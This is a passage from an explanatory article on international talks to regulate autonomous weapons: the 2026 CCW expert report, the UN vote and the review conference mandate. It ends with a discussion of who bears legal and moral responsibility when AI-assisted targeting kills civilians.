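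Air defence is a harder case because people make the important choices before the missile arrives. In Geneva, the chair of the expert group asked delegations whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Hardly any automatic missile defence would meet a requirement for human control if indirect control didn't count. If it does count, diplomats still have to decide how long before an attack people may make the last decision. The interval matters because a captain who sets an Aegis ship to automatic for ten minutes knows roughly what will be in the sky during that time, while one who does so for a month does not.

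### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding.

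An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), asked states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout the life of a weapon. States would test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train both operators and the chain of command to understand its limits. They would also try to prevent unintended bias, including in data sets. Better data would not by itself stop an operator from following a wrong label too readily. A separate, non-binding American-led declaration of 2023 does address this automation bias, by asking states to train personnel against it.

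The word "human" was still in dispute in September. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted it before both "judgment" and "control". "Control" alone might require less of people than "human control" does, because a programmed boundary controls where a drone flies even if no person is watching.

In another United Nations transcript, from before the group adopted the report, the chair also explained which weapons its working definition covers. A weapon counts if it *can* identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its makers intended. Anduril's Altius drones would apparently count, even while orders require an operator to approve each attack. The definition covers a weapon sent against a class of targets, such as "tanks", but not one sent against a particular formation that people have identified. Software that only recommends targets cannot engage them, so the definition excludes it,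 as the American directive does.

States agree on the text's wording more than on its meaning. Turkey declared that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control. It added that the text should not become the basis of a binding instrument. A year earlier, 42 states had said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) calls that statement a highlight of the session.

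### The October vote and the review conference

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states that supported the call. Such resolutions are not binding, but the committee can pass them by majority. The weapons convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

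On 12 November, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the convention's review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The conference began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to elaborate an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be binding.

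The conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The American statement of 2016 suggests one reason, which is that a treaty can hardly fix the right level of judgement if that level changes with the weapon and the situation. Russia has argued at earlier sessions that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

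The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban that also covers weapons people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The group called the new mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

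A ban like the one the Red Cross proposes would rule out the Saker Scout's attacks on infantry, but would probably let Patriot keep firing at missiles. It would not cover a list like Lavender's, because people approved those attacks. The existing duties of verification and precaution will remain the main legal limits on decision support even if the talks succeed.

### Three accounts of who is responsible

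Suppose a database still lists a clinic as a barracks. A reviewer has 86 seconds, the old record and a satellite image that matches it, so she cannot see the error. She approves the strike, and a missile kills 12 patients.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict a machine that keeps learning. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon truly chooses its own targets, he wrote, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned of its limits or a commander who could not predict its choice, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical because just war requires that somebody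 can be held responsible for deaths.

The clinic does not fit this argument well, because anyone could know that buildings change hands and records become outdated without predicting how a learning machine would behave. The argument is stronger if a trained classifier mistakes the clinic for a barracks because of, say, an unusual shadow. Even then, a commander who knows the software's error rate can expect some wrong attacks. She cannot foresee which ones, but she has accepted that some will happen, and others can ask her to justify that decision.

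In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human may be wrongly blamed, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She compared operators to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the Air France crash of 2009.

Her account closely describes the reviewer's position. The log contains the reviewer's name and the time of her approval, but perhaps nothing about who set the pace or failed to update the record. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". If investigators stop at the operator, they punish someone who could not have found the mistake, and the next reviewer will make the same one.

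Defenders of existing law reply that the chain of command and the state already answer for the systems they field. The commander chose the pace and accepted reviews without recent images. The intelligence agency kept an inaccurate record, and the ministry decided how many people would check it. A state owes compensation for violations by its forces, and victims do not have to identify a guilty individual first.

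This reply is most convincing for the clinic, but it is weaker in criminal law. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not act, but here the reviewer committed no crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. A commander who honestly believed the records were accurate would probably go free. One who had read warnings that the records were out of date, as CNN's sources say happened with Minab, would be in a worse position.

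Gaps in criminal responsibility are older than AI. No learning machine was involved in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, yet nobody went to prison for it. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for having been given the wrong target. It also advised against prosecuting senior leaders, because another agency had supplied them with wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The United States paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and later $28 million for the building.

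State responsibility also has a gap, because it requires a violation. Whether there was one here depends on what "feasible" means. If the duty to verify shrinks as the pace increases, the reviewer did everything feasible in her 86 seconds, and perhaps the commander did too. The strike was then a lawful mistake, and the state owes the patients' families nothing, though it may choose to pay. If the duty does not shrink, the commander violated it by setting a pace that left no time to look at a new image, and the state owes compensation.

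Either way, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members of Congress in September that policymakers should ask whether they can audit a system's decisions afterwards. At the same hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that funding for the department's civilian harm data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee on the subject no longer met. The families of the 12 patients would have to show what the staff could have checked, but the force that fired would hold the records that could prove it.
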